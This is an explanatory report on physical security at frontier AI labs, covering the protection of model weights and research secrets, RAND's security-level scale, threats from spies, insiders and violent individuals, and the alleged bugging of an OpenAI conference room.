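# Physical security at AI labs: covert intrusion, insiders and the theft of secrets

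## What does an AI lab have to protect, and where is it?

Physical security at AI labs means protecting their offices, data centres, equipment and staff from people who steal by getting inside or by recruiting someone already there. The labs, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, AI systems that match or exceed the best capabilities of their day. States, competitors and criminals all have reasons to want what these companies hold. They can try to hack in over the internet, but some secrets are easier to steal in person, by photographing a whiteboard, listening to a meeting, taking a laptop or remembering what was seen or said.

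### Model weights

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by adjusting these numbers over and over, using vast amounts of data and thousands of specialised chips, until it performs well. The weights are stored as files and, like any other files, can be copied perfectly.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the finished weights avoids those costs. According to RAND, the thief would still need chips to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). The thief would also need the architecture, the model's layout before training begins, but might be able to infer it from the weights. Thiergart, who co-leads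 the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that works on defences against the most capable states, said in her 2025 conference talk *Security* that a thief can also remove the developer's safety training.

Most copies of the weights sit on servers in data centres, which a lab may own or rent from a cloud provider. In a rented data centre, the guards and repair technicians may not work for the lab. RAND distinguished five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research on the trained model, the lab's internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installations where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. There may also be unplanned copies, such as backups, leftover snapshots from training, or a duplicate that a researcher meant to delete. RAND illustrates the risk with a case from outside AI, in which a thief stole a laptop holding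 personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving soldiers from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were still sometimes on researchers' laptops. She named no lab and expected the practice to fade, so this is weak evidence about any particular company. If she was right, some labs were not restricting weights to servers, a precaution RAND considers fairly basic.

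### Algorithmic insights

The knowledge of how to build a model is a separate asset. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern a model's initial training, such as a better architecture or a cleverer way to select data. Others apply afterwards, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained further towards the ones they prefer. Others make a finished model cheaper to run. Knowing which experiments failed also counts, since it saves a rival from repeating them.

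These insights are very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A thief who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication would have had no product to run, but could have improved every language model he trained from then on. He would still have needed chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who had them.

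Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Chinese company DeepSeek to show how far ideas can substitute for hardware. Its models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with, by public accounts, about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The example is weaker than it looks, because the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported covered only the computing for its final training run, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

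It is hard to find every place where an insight is recorded or shared. The same training recipe may exist as code on a developer's machine, a page in a shared document, a slide for executives and a lunch conversation among three people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add email attachments, chat logs, abandoned code repositories and drafts of conference papers. They also warn that an internal AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may suggest a secret technique to an employee who has no permission to read it. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, is compact enough that someone could have given it away on an overheard phone call.

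### Keys, plans and people

A cryptographic key is a short string of digits that unlocks an encrypted file or proves to a machine that a request is genuine. A thief who already has a lab's encrypted weights needs only the key to decrypt them. Good practice is to keep keys in a dedicated management system, but they also end up in password files and on paper, and RAND cites a finding that 57 percent of employees write passwords on sticky notes. Some staff in operations or legal departments have emergency access to every relevant key. RAND's experts worried about these staff in particular, because such access bypasses most other defences.

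Attackers can also reach a lab's secrets through its employees' homes. In the breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, the attackers got into an employee's personal computer through an outdated media program, using a flaw the vendor had fixed more than two years earlier. They captured the employee's password by recording keystrokes, then used it to reach the company's sensitive material.

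Plans and conversations are a looser category, and RAND's two reports do not treat business plans as a separate asset. This category includes what a lab means to build next, when it will release it and what it will pay for chips. Such information can be found in meeting rooms, executives' offices and video calls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify research reviews, debugging sessions and architecture discussions as targets for an eavesdropper seeking research, since staff there talk through ideas that may not yet be written down. They also recount a case from diplomacy, where the value of bugging a room is easier to see. In 2004, Australian agents planted listening devices in East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil revenues worth billions of dollars.

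Finally, employees carry a lab's secrets in their memories. A lab can take back a laptop when a researcher resigns, but the researcher will still remember the work at the next job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not realise that something they know is a trade secret. Current employees travel to conferences and work from hotel rooms, where their devices are harder to guard than in the office. Devices are also vulnerable at borders, whichever country the traveller is entering. RAND mentions a NASA engineer whom US border officers pressed into handing over his work phone for a search when he returned from Chile. It also mentions Carlos Gutierrez, a US commerce secretary, whose laptop's contents are believed to have been copied during an official trip to China in 2007.

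### Why one kind of protection will not do

These assets differ greatly in size. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, fills 2.1 terabytes. A full eight-hour working day of talk in a meeting room, recorded at 32 kilobits a second, fills about 115 megabytes, so the model is some 18,000 times larger. A typical strong encryption key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and a research idea may fit in a sentence of 150 characters.

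A hidden device that could transmit just fast enough to carry that speech would send the day's conversation as it happened and the key in under a hundredth of a second, but it would need more than 16 years to send the weights.

A lab can protect weights partly by watching for, or limiting, large flows of data. RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes their theft easier to notice or prevent. Monitoring data flows doesn't protect a secret that fits in a sentence, and it works less well against someone at the server than against someone connecting over a network. Copying 2.1 terabytes of weights takes four hours and 40 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but only 35 minutes with a pocket-sized drive that writes a gigabyte a second. Physical security for weights is therefore largely about who can get near the machines and what they can plug in. For insights and plans,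 it has to cover a much larger number of places, including everywhere people talk, write and work.

### Insiders, covert entry and remote attack

An insider is an employee, contractor or vendor who misuses access that the lab granted them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues class this as unauthorised acquisition once the insider passes material to someone who should not have it, even if the insider's own access was valid. An employee whose password a hacker has stolen is a victim, not an insider, although the two cases can look identical in the access logs. Covert entry means getting into a building, room or device without authority and without anyone noticing. In a remote attack, the attacker reaches the lab's systems over a network without going near the premises.

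Real operations combine hacking, physical intrusion and the use of insiders. The best-known case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It exploited at least four flaws unknown to the makers of the programs it attacked, but the plant's control systems were not on the internet. According to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers first broke into five suppliers and set up front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant, where he allegedly plugged in a USB device. To the plant's staff, the mechanic was a contractor with a reason to be there. An attacker targeting a lab might similarly bribe a technician to fit a device that gives hackers elsewhere a way in, or hack the badge system so that a burglar can walk through the door. Extra spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another, as RAND stresses, because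 each gap can be a separate route to the weights.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How much protection a lab needs depends on who might attack it. The 2024 report introduced the scale that Thiergart and others in the field now use. The scale sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior advantages behind a single operation. Each capacity has a matching Security Level, SL1 to SL5, for a system that should withstand such an attack.

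| Level | Attacker to withstand | People and time | Budget | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major infrastructure; or, for an insider, access to sensitive resources |
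| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC5, the top category of attacker, means an effort comparable to about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working on one target for years with up to $1 billion. Even the strongest states mount only a handful of these operations, whereas they can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but is more cautious about a system at SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them.

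The table's definitions mention specialists in physical operations and in recruiting human sources only from OC4 upwards, but insiders appear at OC3. This puts one disgruntled senior researcher in the same category as a ten-person criminal gang. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though some of the measures differ.

For each level, RAND lists the minimum measures a system should have, including all those from the levels below. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight, so that a single failure does not compromise the system. These numbers, like the rest of the scale, are based on expert judgement, not measurement. The 32 specialists RAND interviewed largely agreed about the bottom of the scale but disagreed strongly about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system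 could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The SL5 Task Force has since drafted a standard for it.

The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends the scale from weights to insights. It keeps the five attackers and adds five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, on top of suitable protection for the weights. A lab can choose its weight and insight levels separately, for example level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. The report lists 44 attack vectors, which are single techniques that an attacker might combine, and marks six as new: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out in conversation, former employees, and poisoned training data that makes a model leak. Only the last is mainly a software problem. The evidence is again expert opinion, this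 time from 20 participants, only one of whom listed AI research as a specialty.

The insight levels differ most in who may know what. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow an imaginary researcher who selects training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data. At ISL1, strangers cannot log in, but she and every other employee can open the whole recipe. At ISL2, she has to ask, and the other team's leader gives her a summary. By ISL3, the recipe has a codeword and its own non-disclosure agreement, and a monitored channel logs what she receives. At ISL4, two people must approve the request, and each team's files have separate encryption keys. At ISL5, the teams work in separate shielded buildings, she does not know who is on the other team, and two people together hand over the summary on a storage device. ISL5 also includes living quarters on site.

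## Who would target a lab in person, and how do they reach its staff?

RAND's scale sorts attackers by what they can spend, but who targets a lab in person depends on what they want. Foreign intelligence services want secrets and prefer to steal them unnoticed. Competitors want whatever saves them time, and criminals want money. Some people hostile to AI want to stop the companies or hurt the people who run them, and have no interest in secrets. Police records document threats against AI labs' staff, but most public evidence of spies approaching such people comes from neighbouring industries.

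### Foreign intelligence services

The most detailed recent allegation concerns a technology and defence company in Palo Alto, not an AI lab. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced an indictment accusing Igor D'iu, a Russian national, of spying on the company's employees because the company was helping Ukraine. According to the FBI's account in *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the people directing D'iu sent him to a coffee shop near the office to pick out employees and photograph their laptop screens. They also allegedly told him to place his laptop near the company so that they could connect to it remotely and try to collect information. He allegedly looked up several employees' home addresses and, on 3 September, followed one woman's car for nearly 30 miles, running a red light to keep up. She called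 911, the police told her to drive to a station, and he stopped following her.

FBI agents who searched his home in October say they found about $18,000 in cash, a notebook with ten addresses matching employees, and profiles of at least three of them. The profiles listed relatives' names, education, past jobs, and strengths and weaknesses. According to the Kyiv Independent's *'Unacceptable attempt at intimidation'* (2026), prosecutors say his contacts recruited him over Telegram, and he faces up to 21 years in prison. No court had ruled on the charges when prosecutors announced them.

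If the FBI's account is right, D'iu gathered all this without entering the company's building. A list of someone's weaknesses would be useful to a recruiter or a blackmailer, although the reported charges do not include an attempt to recruit anyone. The alleged motive here was the war, so we can only guess whether Russia would make the same effort to target an AI lab.

China's interest in AI hardware is better documented than any approach to lab staff. DNA India's *Did China's spy agency run a 2-year campaign to smuggle Nvidia chips?* relays New York Times reporting that the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, spent at least two years helping Chinese companies obtain restricted chips and gathering intelligence on the chip industry. A working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, reportedly led the effort. In April, according to Free Press Journal's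 *Nvidia Chip Scandal*, Chen also told the ministry to overcome the "blockades" that limit China's access to technologies such as AI. China calls the espionage allegations fabricated. Stealing model weights or training methods would fit the same task, but that is an inference from motive. Neither report describes an MSS officer approaching an employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

Some former officials and lab staff are much surer that spies are at work. Holden Triplett, who led the FBI's offices in Russia and China and co-founded a security consultancy, says there are over 1,000 intelligence personnel in Silicon Valley, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *矽谷籠罩間諜陰霾 AI大廠發出警告*. NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, is 90 percent certain that spies have already got into the big labs. Neither figure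 comes with evidence that an outsider could check.

Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never hears about the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations. Triplett says companies keep quiet even when they catch a spy. Both points are plausible, so the shortage of public cases is weak evidence that labs are safe, but neither point helps establish whether there are 100 spies or 1,000.

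### Competitors and criminals

Competitors usually gain a rival's knowledge by hiring its staff, which is legal unless the new recruit brings secrets with them. An October 2026 Wall Street Journal article mentions litigation between OpenAI and Apple over claims that poached employees took confidential files. Elon Musk's xAI has made a similar claim against an engineer who left for OpenAI. These are allegations by companies in lawsuits, not court findings.

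Less is on record about competitors who spy in person. In 2025, a committee of the US House of Representatives complained that Futurewei, a subsidiary of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, had for years shared a campus in Santa Clara with the chip designer Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *US govt committee slams Nvidia over shared campus with banned Huawei affiliate* (2025) adds that the committee cited a civil case about a private telecoms summit from which Facebook, the host, had barred Huawei. Futurewei's employees allegedly registered under fake US company names to get in, then wrote reports for product teams and executives in China. The shared campus shows only that Futurewei's employees were close to Nvidia. The alleged false registrations are more relevant to labs, which also hold events for outside guests.

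The threat from criminals after money is mostly inferred. A lab at SL3 should be able to withstand a crime syndicate. A gang could try to sell what it stole, or demand a ransom to keep it off the internet. But stolen weights are useful only to a buyer with chips, and a lab that paid could never be sure the thieves had deleted their copy. Sending someone to the premises also risks an arrest that the gang could avoid by hacking from abroad.

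### Threats and violence in 2026

On 10 April 2026, an attacker tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he has pleaded not guilty. Officers found a manifesto that called for killing AI chief executives and investors, according to a July Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

Five days later, a man got into Anthropic's lobby by tailgating (following an authorised person through a controlled door). He showed a guard an envelope marked with a top executive's name and said that he needed to warn someone and that the executive was "going to be killed". The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. The same month, according to police records, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a fake name posted a threat to skin employees' children. He said he did not really want to hurt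 anyone, and police did not arrest him. In June, Anthropic reported an Oklahoma man who wanted a refund and had written that he would come to the office with his pistol.

None of these people appears to have been after secrets, but the incidents show how easily a stranger can get near a lab's staff. The attacker knew where Altman lived, and the man in the lobby got through the door without any equipment. The guard intercepted him, and a lobby is the least protected part of an office, but a thief could start the same way.

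It is harder to say how fast the danger is growing. Liferaft, which monitors online threats for large companies, found that threats against AI chiefs and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May, then fell somewhat in June. This measures what people write online, not what they do, and Liferaft has a commercial interest in such threats. RAND's scale doesn't help either, because it covers the theft of weights and does not rate people who want to burn down a building or kill an executive.

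### How outsiders approach an employee

RAND lists five ways an attacker could use people to commit theft. Three target individuals: bribes and cooperation, extortion, and candidate placement, in which the attacker gets its own person hired. The other two, organisational leverage attacks and organisationally approved access, concern the company itself, as their names suggest. RAND has no separate entry for seduction or abduction.

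RAND's experts rated how feasible each technique was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each rating is the rough likelihood that the most capable attacker in the category would succeed in a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. A high rating for bribery would therefore be a poor guide to the risk at a lab with good staff controls. RAND included countermeasures at the matching security level for any technique rated above 1. An insider threat programme first appears at SL3, and RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest remaining risks for a system at SL2.

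The experts agreed that insiders were a serious danger, but their ratings for human intelligence and physical break-ins varied widely. The ratings are best read as a rough ranking of the threats.

#### Befriending

The best account of what labs fear is the Mint article, which describes OpenAI's staff training. In one scenario, a stranger with a child keeps appearing at a San Francisco playground where an OpenAI employee takes their child. The stranger makes small talk, asks about the employee's work and turns out to be a spy. OpenAI has used this story to make staff more alert, but there is no evidence that it happened.

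People familiar with the training told the Wall Street Journal that it also covers offers of money, eavesdropping in cafés and seduction. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use screen protectors on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards after use in case kitchen or cleaning staff are compromised. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. OpenAI was giving this training before the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an employee whom prosecutors accuse of planting a recording device in a conference room.

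A meeting that looks accidental may have been planned. Mark Trott, who spent more than ten years in counterintelligence at the FBI's San Francisco office and now works for a security company, says in World Journal that spies study a target's social media and documents for weak points. Sometimes, he says, they also hire private investigators to learn the person's routine before arranging a chance encounter. The FBI's allegations against D'iu include the same early steps, involving home addresses, car journeys and personal profiles, but no friendly approach.

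Befriending a researcher works better for stealing algorithmic insights than for stealing weights, because a researcher can let an insight slip in a sentence. To get weights, the new friend would have to persuade the researcher to copy files or plug something in, and by then most people would realise what was going on.

#### Job offers and consulting fees

In a 2026 FBI video, the bureau's counterintelligence chief, Roman Rozhavsky, said that foreign officers and their proxies now pose as online consulting companies with AI-generated personas, according to Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage*. They first pay an employee for something harmless, such as a research paper or a policy analysis, and later ask for company secrets or classified data. By then the employee has taken their money and may find it awkward to stop or to tell anyone.

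A job offer can serve the same purpose, even if it is real. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of AI trade secrets. Silicon UK's *Former Google Chinese Staffer Charged With Stealing AI Secrets* summarises the original 2024 indictment, which alleged that the head of a young Beijing company emailed Ding in June 2022 about an offer to become its chief technology officer. The indictment dated his first uploads of Google files to 21 May, about three weeks before the emails, so either the two had been in touch earlier or Ding began copying before anyone offered him the job.

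Ding also applied to a Chinese talent programme, a government scheme that rewards researchers abroad for bringing their knowledge to China. ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage* lists salaries, research funds and lab space among the rewards. These schemes advertise for applicants, so a thief may come forward without a spy approaching him, which makes recruitment hard for a lab to spot. AI researchers also get genuine offers from rivals, start-ups and universities, and an offer from a company that wants stolen files may look much the same.

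#### Placing a candidate

An attacker can also try to get someone hired instead of turning an existing employee. Rozhavsky described foreign workers who get remote jobs at US companies under stolen identities. Accomplices in the United States hide the workers' location by supplying them with computers or a network connection. The job gives the worker a legitimate login but no access to the building, so these cases are only a partial precedent for physical theft.

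Placing someone in an office takes more effort, since the person has to attend interviews and turn up for work. A contractor that supplies cleaners or repair technicians may be an easier way in than a research team, though that is a guess. The leading AI companies have quickly added thousands of employees, which probably makes both routes easier.

#### Bribery

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges Two Individuals With Acting As Agents Of The PRC* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the MSS allegedly pays and recruits people in America. The alleged targets were members of the US Navy. The complaint against the two men, Yuance Chen and Liren Lai, alleges that in January 2022 they arranged for others to leave a backpack with at least $10,000 in a locker at a recreation centre in Livermore, California, as payment for national security information that the MSS had already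 received.

Starting in 2022, the MSS allegedly told Chen to contact a Navy employee over social media. In 2025, he toured an aircraft carrier with the employee and passed information about the employee to the MSS. The MSS also coached him on what to tell potential recruits about payment, according to the complaint. If the dates are right, MSS officers spent about three years on one contact.

Saudi Arabia bribed Ahmad Abouammo, a Twitter employee, to pass on users' private information, and paid him what prosecutors said was hundreds of thousands of dollars. A well-paid AI researcher might be harder to tempt with such sums than a cleaner or a night-shift technician, who can also get close to whiteboards and machines. OpenAI's rule about whiteboards suggests that the company has considered this risk.

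### Seduction and blackmail

OpenAI's trainers tell a story about a US diplomat in Russia. Spies sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, then a red-haired woman after he turned the first away, and finally a young man. The evidence that anyone has tried this on AI lab staff is much weaker. In October 2025, Hindustan Times' *‘Beautiful’ female spies are using ‘sex warfare’ to steal Silicon Valley secrets* repeated claims that consultants had made to The Times of London. One said he had received many LinkedIn requests from what he called the same type of attractive young Chinese woman. Another, an unnamed former counterintelligence officer, described a Russian woman who had married a colleague in the aerospace industry and called such marriages prevalent. Neither account rests on a court record, and both men advise companies on such risks.

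The most prominent recent case shows how hard such suspicions are to settle. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, resigned in November 2026 after reports of an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive at a major Nvidia customer. According to Hindustan Times' *Alice Huang Had Ties to China’s Intelligence Network*, people who knew of the US intelligence said that she was in contact with Chinese intelligence during the affair, but that nothing proved China had told her to collect information on him. Some officials called the links circumstantial, because China often compels business leaders to stay in contact with its security services.

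On 11 November, Tatlow (2026), in *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?*, wrote that US intelligence officials had concluded that she was an MSS asset. Later that month, Reuters found the officials divided. Business Standard's *US officials divided over Chinese spying claims after Jensen Huang's return*, which carries the Reuters report, gives their positions:

- The FBI's assessment was that the intelligence did not show her to be an officer or an asset of Chinese intelligence.
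- The CIA said the reporting did not clearly show that she held sensitive national security information or passed it to China, but it allowed that new evidence might emerge.
- Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had written in a classified memo that the MSS had recruited her, potentially as an asset, according to an earlier New York Times report.

Nvidia says no secrets were compromised, China denies the espionage allegations, and Reuters could not reach Alice Huang. Jensen Huang got his job back after eleven days, according to cash.ch's *US-Geheimdienste offenbar uneins über Spionageverdacht im Nvidia-Skandal*.

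These officials agreed on the underlying facts but not on what she was. A lab's security team, with no intercepted messages to read, would be less likely to judge an employee's new partner correctly. The partner also may not start out as a spy. An intelligence service can learn of an ordinary relationship and later pressure either person.

Seduction can also lead to blackmail. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses companies' security, told the Wall Street Journal that intruders may be looking for personal secrets to use to exploit or blackmail someone. These could include an affair, debts or an undeclared second job. RAND lists extortion as an attack vector, but the press accounts of 2026 describe no case of a blackmailer forcing a lab employee to hand over secrets. Victims have good reason to keep quiet, so such cases may have gone unreported.

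### Pressure on families, and abduction

An employee with relatives in an authoritarian country can be pressured through them, however well the employee behaves. China's Ministry of State Security closely monitors Chinese nationals living overseas, partly through WeChat, according to the Hindustan Times article on Alice Huang. An officer who wants help can mention a parent's job or a brother's passport without making an open threat. This is a reasonable fear, but there is no public case involving a frontier lab's staff.

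The nearest documented comparison is Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to make certain US residents return to China rather than to obtain secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice charged nine people over the campaign, alleging that they watched, harassed and stalked their targets on the orders of Chinese officials. One defendant, a Chinese prosecutor, allegedly travelled to the United States, directed the harassment and had a co-conspirator destroy evidence. The charges suggest that China was willing to coerce people on American soil, but they don't show that it would do so to obtain trade secrets, which it may be able to buy with less risk.

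As far as news reports show, nobody has abducted an employee of an AI lab, but kidnappers have abducted owners of cryptocurrency. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, and demanded a ransom. They cut off one of his fingers before police rescued him.

The comparison with AI staff is imperfect, because someone who holds cryptocurrency can often transfer it from a phone within minutes, and the kidnapper can then spend it. Few lab employees could hand over terabytes of weights so quickly, and fewer still if the lab requires a second person's approval. Employees with emergency access to encryption keys most resemble cryptocurrency holders. Kidnappers might also want a researcher's knowledge, but an abduction would alert the lab and the police at once, and an intelligence service that wants to go unnoticed has easier options.

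The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising the country's leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid trips to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that the US might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. Detention is the easiest form of abduction for a state, because it can detain people at its own border and call it law enforcement.

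### Protecting people away from the office

Technology companies are spending more on executive protection, which means bodyguards, guarded homes and advance checks on places an executive will visit. In 2025, 38.1 percent of technology companies in the S&P 500 share index disclosed such spending, up from 26.8 percent in 2021, according to an analysis by the research firm Equilar that Hindustan Times cited. The software company Palantir spent nearly $3 million, 150 percent more than the year before. Oracle's spending rose from $3 million to $5.6 million, mostly for the home of its founder, Larry Ellison.

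Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024. A security employee there wrote online that his job in 2025 was to protect the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and soon grew to include protecting the founders, other senior executives and their families. The company also keeps track of people whose behaviour worries it, and says it was already tracking several of the people it reported to the police. Such tracking should help against someone who makes threats before acting, but is less likely to help against a spy, who has good reason to seem harmless.

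Bodyguards also protect the wrong people if the aim is to stop theft. A lab can guard a handful of executives, but hundreds of researchers and technicians may know or handle something worth stealing. The woman whom D'iu allegedly followed was driving alone and had to rely on the police. Most staff get advice rather than guards. OpenAI's ban on logos outside the office costs almost nothing and makes employees harder to spot, both for spies and for people angry about AI, but it does little against someone who already has their names and addresses.

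A lab can lend an employee an empty laptop for a trip, ask for the itinerary in advance and advise against certain countries. These precautions make sense because a spy service is safest operating in its own country. The MSS cultivates foreign contacts in face-to-face meetings inside China, and Chen allegedly met its officers in Guangzhou in 2024 and again in 2025. An empty laptop doesn't protect what the traveller knows, but a ban on visiting family would affect foreign-born staff most. Some might travel anyway and hide it, which would leave them open to blackmail.

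Contact reporting asks employees to tell the security team when an outsider takes an unusual interest in their work, offers odd consulting jobs or turns up too often. One report may mean little, but several about the same person would be worth investigating. RAND includes a programme for reporting security risks at SL3. Contact reporting depends on employees noticing the approach and being willing to admit it. Jensen Huang first described his relationship with Alice Huang as ordinary dealings with a customer, according to Free Press Journal, and acknowledged an affair only after the New York Times had reported the spying suspicions. Employees are more likely to come forward early if they know they will not lose their job over an embarrassing report.

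The government can warn people about threats that their company cannot discover itself. In a defensive briefing, officials tell a person that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them. US officials had intelligence about Alice Huang for months, and advisers twice raised it with President Trump. According to the New York Times account in Free Press Journal, nobody in the administration gave Jensen Huang a defensive briefing.

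## What happened in the OpenAI conference-room recording case?

In the best-known case of alleged covert recording at an AI lab, federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an engineer at OpenAI, of using or trying to use a hidden device to record private conversations in an executive conference room in San Francisco. He has pleaded not guilty and is due to stand trial in January 2027. The only charge is unlawful interception of conversations, but several senior US officials have called the case a threat to national security. Much of the argument in court has been about whether any evidence supports that claim.

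### From his hiring to his arrest

OpenAI hired Alfozan in July 2025. He is a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who studied at MIT, worked at Meta for five years and became a permanent US resident in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room*. His Saudi ties were public. RAED Ventures, a Riyadh venture capital firm, lists him as a venture partner, and he said on an Arabic-language podcast that he wanted to build expertise in America before going home. OpenAI could have learned of the RAED role before hiring him, but many foreign engineers who have never stolen anything have similar profiles.

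Prosecutors allege that he used an internal productivity tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. He also asked where "leadership and exec" meetings and meetings with outside partners were held, according to the Justice Department announcement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). In September 2026, cameras filmed him near one executive conference room nearly a dozen times, according to the complaint, as reported in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*.

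Between 24 and 30 September, someone using a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife allegedly asked how to build, install and hide an audio recorder. Some of the prompts, from 27 and 28 September, matched identifying details of the device that OpenAI later found. The defence could dispute who typed the prompts, although the lawyers have not done so in their reported statements.

OpenAI concluded that someone put the device in the room on or about Monday 28 September. Its security team found it that Wednesday, plugged into the back of a television. The company then installed a camera, which prosecutors say filmed Alfozan entering the room and checking behind the television. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* dates that footage to 5 October. In the complaint's account, he had come back to look for the device. This makes more sense than KQED's caption,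 which describes him as planting it, because OpenAI had found it five days earlier.

In the days before his arrest, OpenAI staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found Alfozan's wallet, his identification and a second, similar device. FBI agents arrested him on Friday 9 October. OpenAI fired him the same day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). The court unsealed the complaint on 13 October, the day he first appeared in court.

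OpenAI said it had evidence that the employee planned to place more devices around the building. It also said it had no indication "at this time" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Even if that is accurate, a microphone in a meeting room could have picked up other valuable secrets. The Justice Department says that meetings there often covered proprietary research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

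Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and urged people not to make assumptions because his client is Saudi. He also pointed out that prosecutors had charged Alfozan under a recording statute, not as a foreign agent. As far as press reports show, neither Pernik nor David Rizk, who later argued for Alfozan's release, has publicly explained who put the device in the room or why. A defendant has no duty to do so before trial.

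### Why the charge is interception

Federal law covers hidden microphones in the same chapter as wiretaps. According to the contents list in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications* (2011), Section 2511 prohibits the interception and disclosure of wire, oral and electronic communications. To intercept a conversation means to acquire its contents with a device, so overhearing a colleague doesn't count. The law protects a spoken conversation only if the speakers expect that nobody is intercepting it and the circumstances justify that expectation. It would normally protect people in a closed conference room, but might not protect people talking loudly in a lobby.

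The law covers anyone who uses a device for this purpose or tries to, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the device captured any speech. That helped in October, when they had the device, the footage and the chatbot prompts, but no recording from the room. A theft case would have been hard to build without showing what Alfozan had taken.

It matters which meetings Alfozan attended because federal law allows people to record a conversation if they take part in it or a participant has agreed to the recording. This exception does not apply if they record in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, but the charge here is federal. In November, prosecutors wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" Alfozan recorded many meetings he neither attended nor had authority to attend, according to *Prosecutors Seek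 to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), an article by Focal News, a small local outlet. If prosecutors can prove this, he cannot rely on his own consent for those meetings.

The more serious charges require evidence about secrets, intentions or a foreign government:

| Offence | What prosecutors must show, in brief | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful interception | The accused intentionally used, or tried to use, a device to capture a private conversation | 5 years |
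| Theft of trade secrets | The accused took a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, knowing or intending that this would harm the owner | 10 years |
| Economic espionage | The accused took a trade secret, knowing or intending that this would benefit a foreign government or its agents | 15 years |
| Acting as an undeclared foreign agent | The accused acted under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the attorney general | 10 years |

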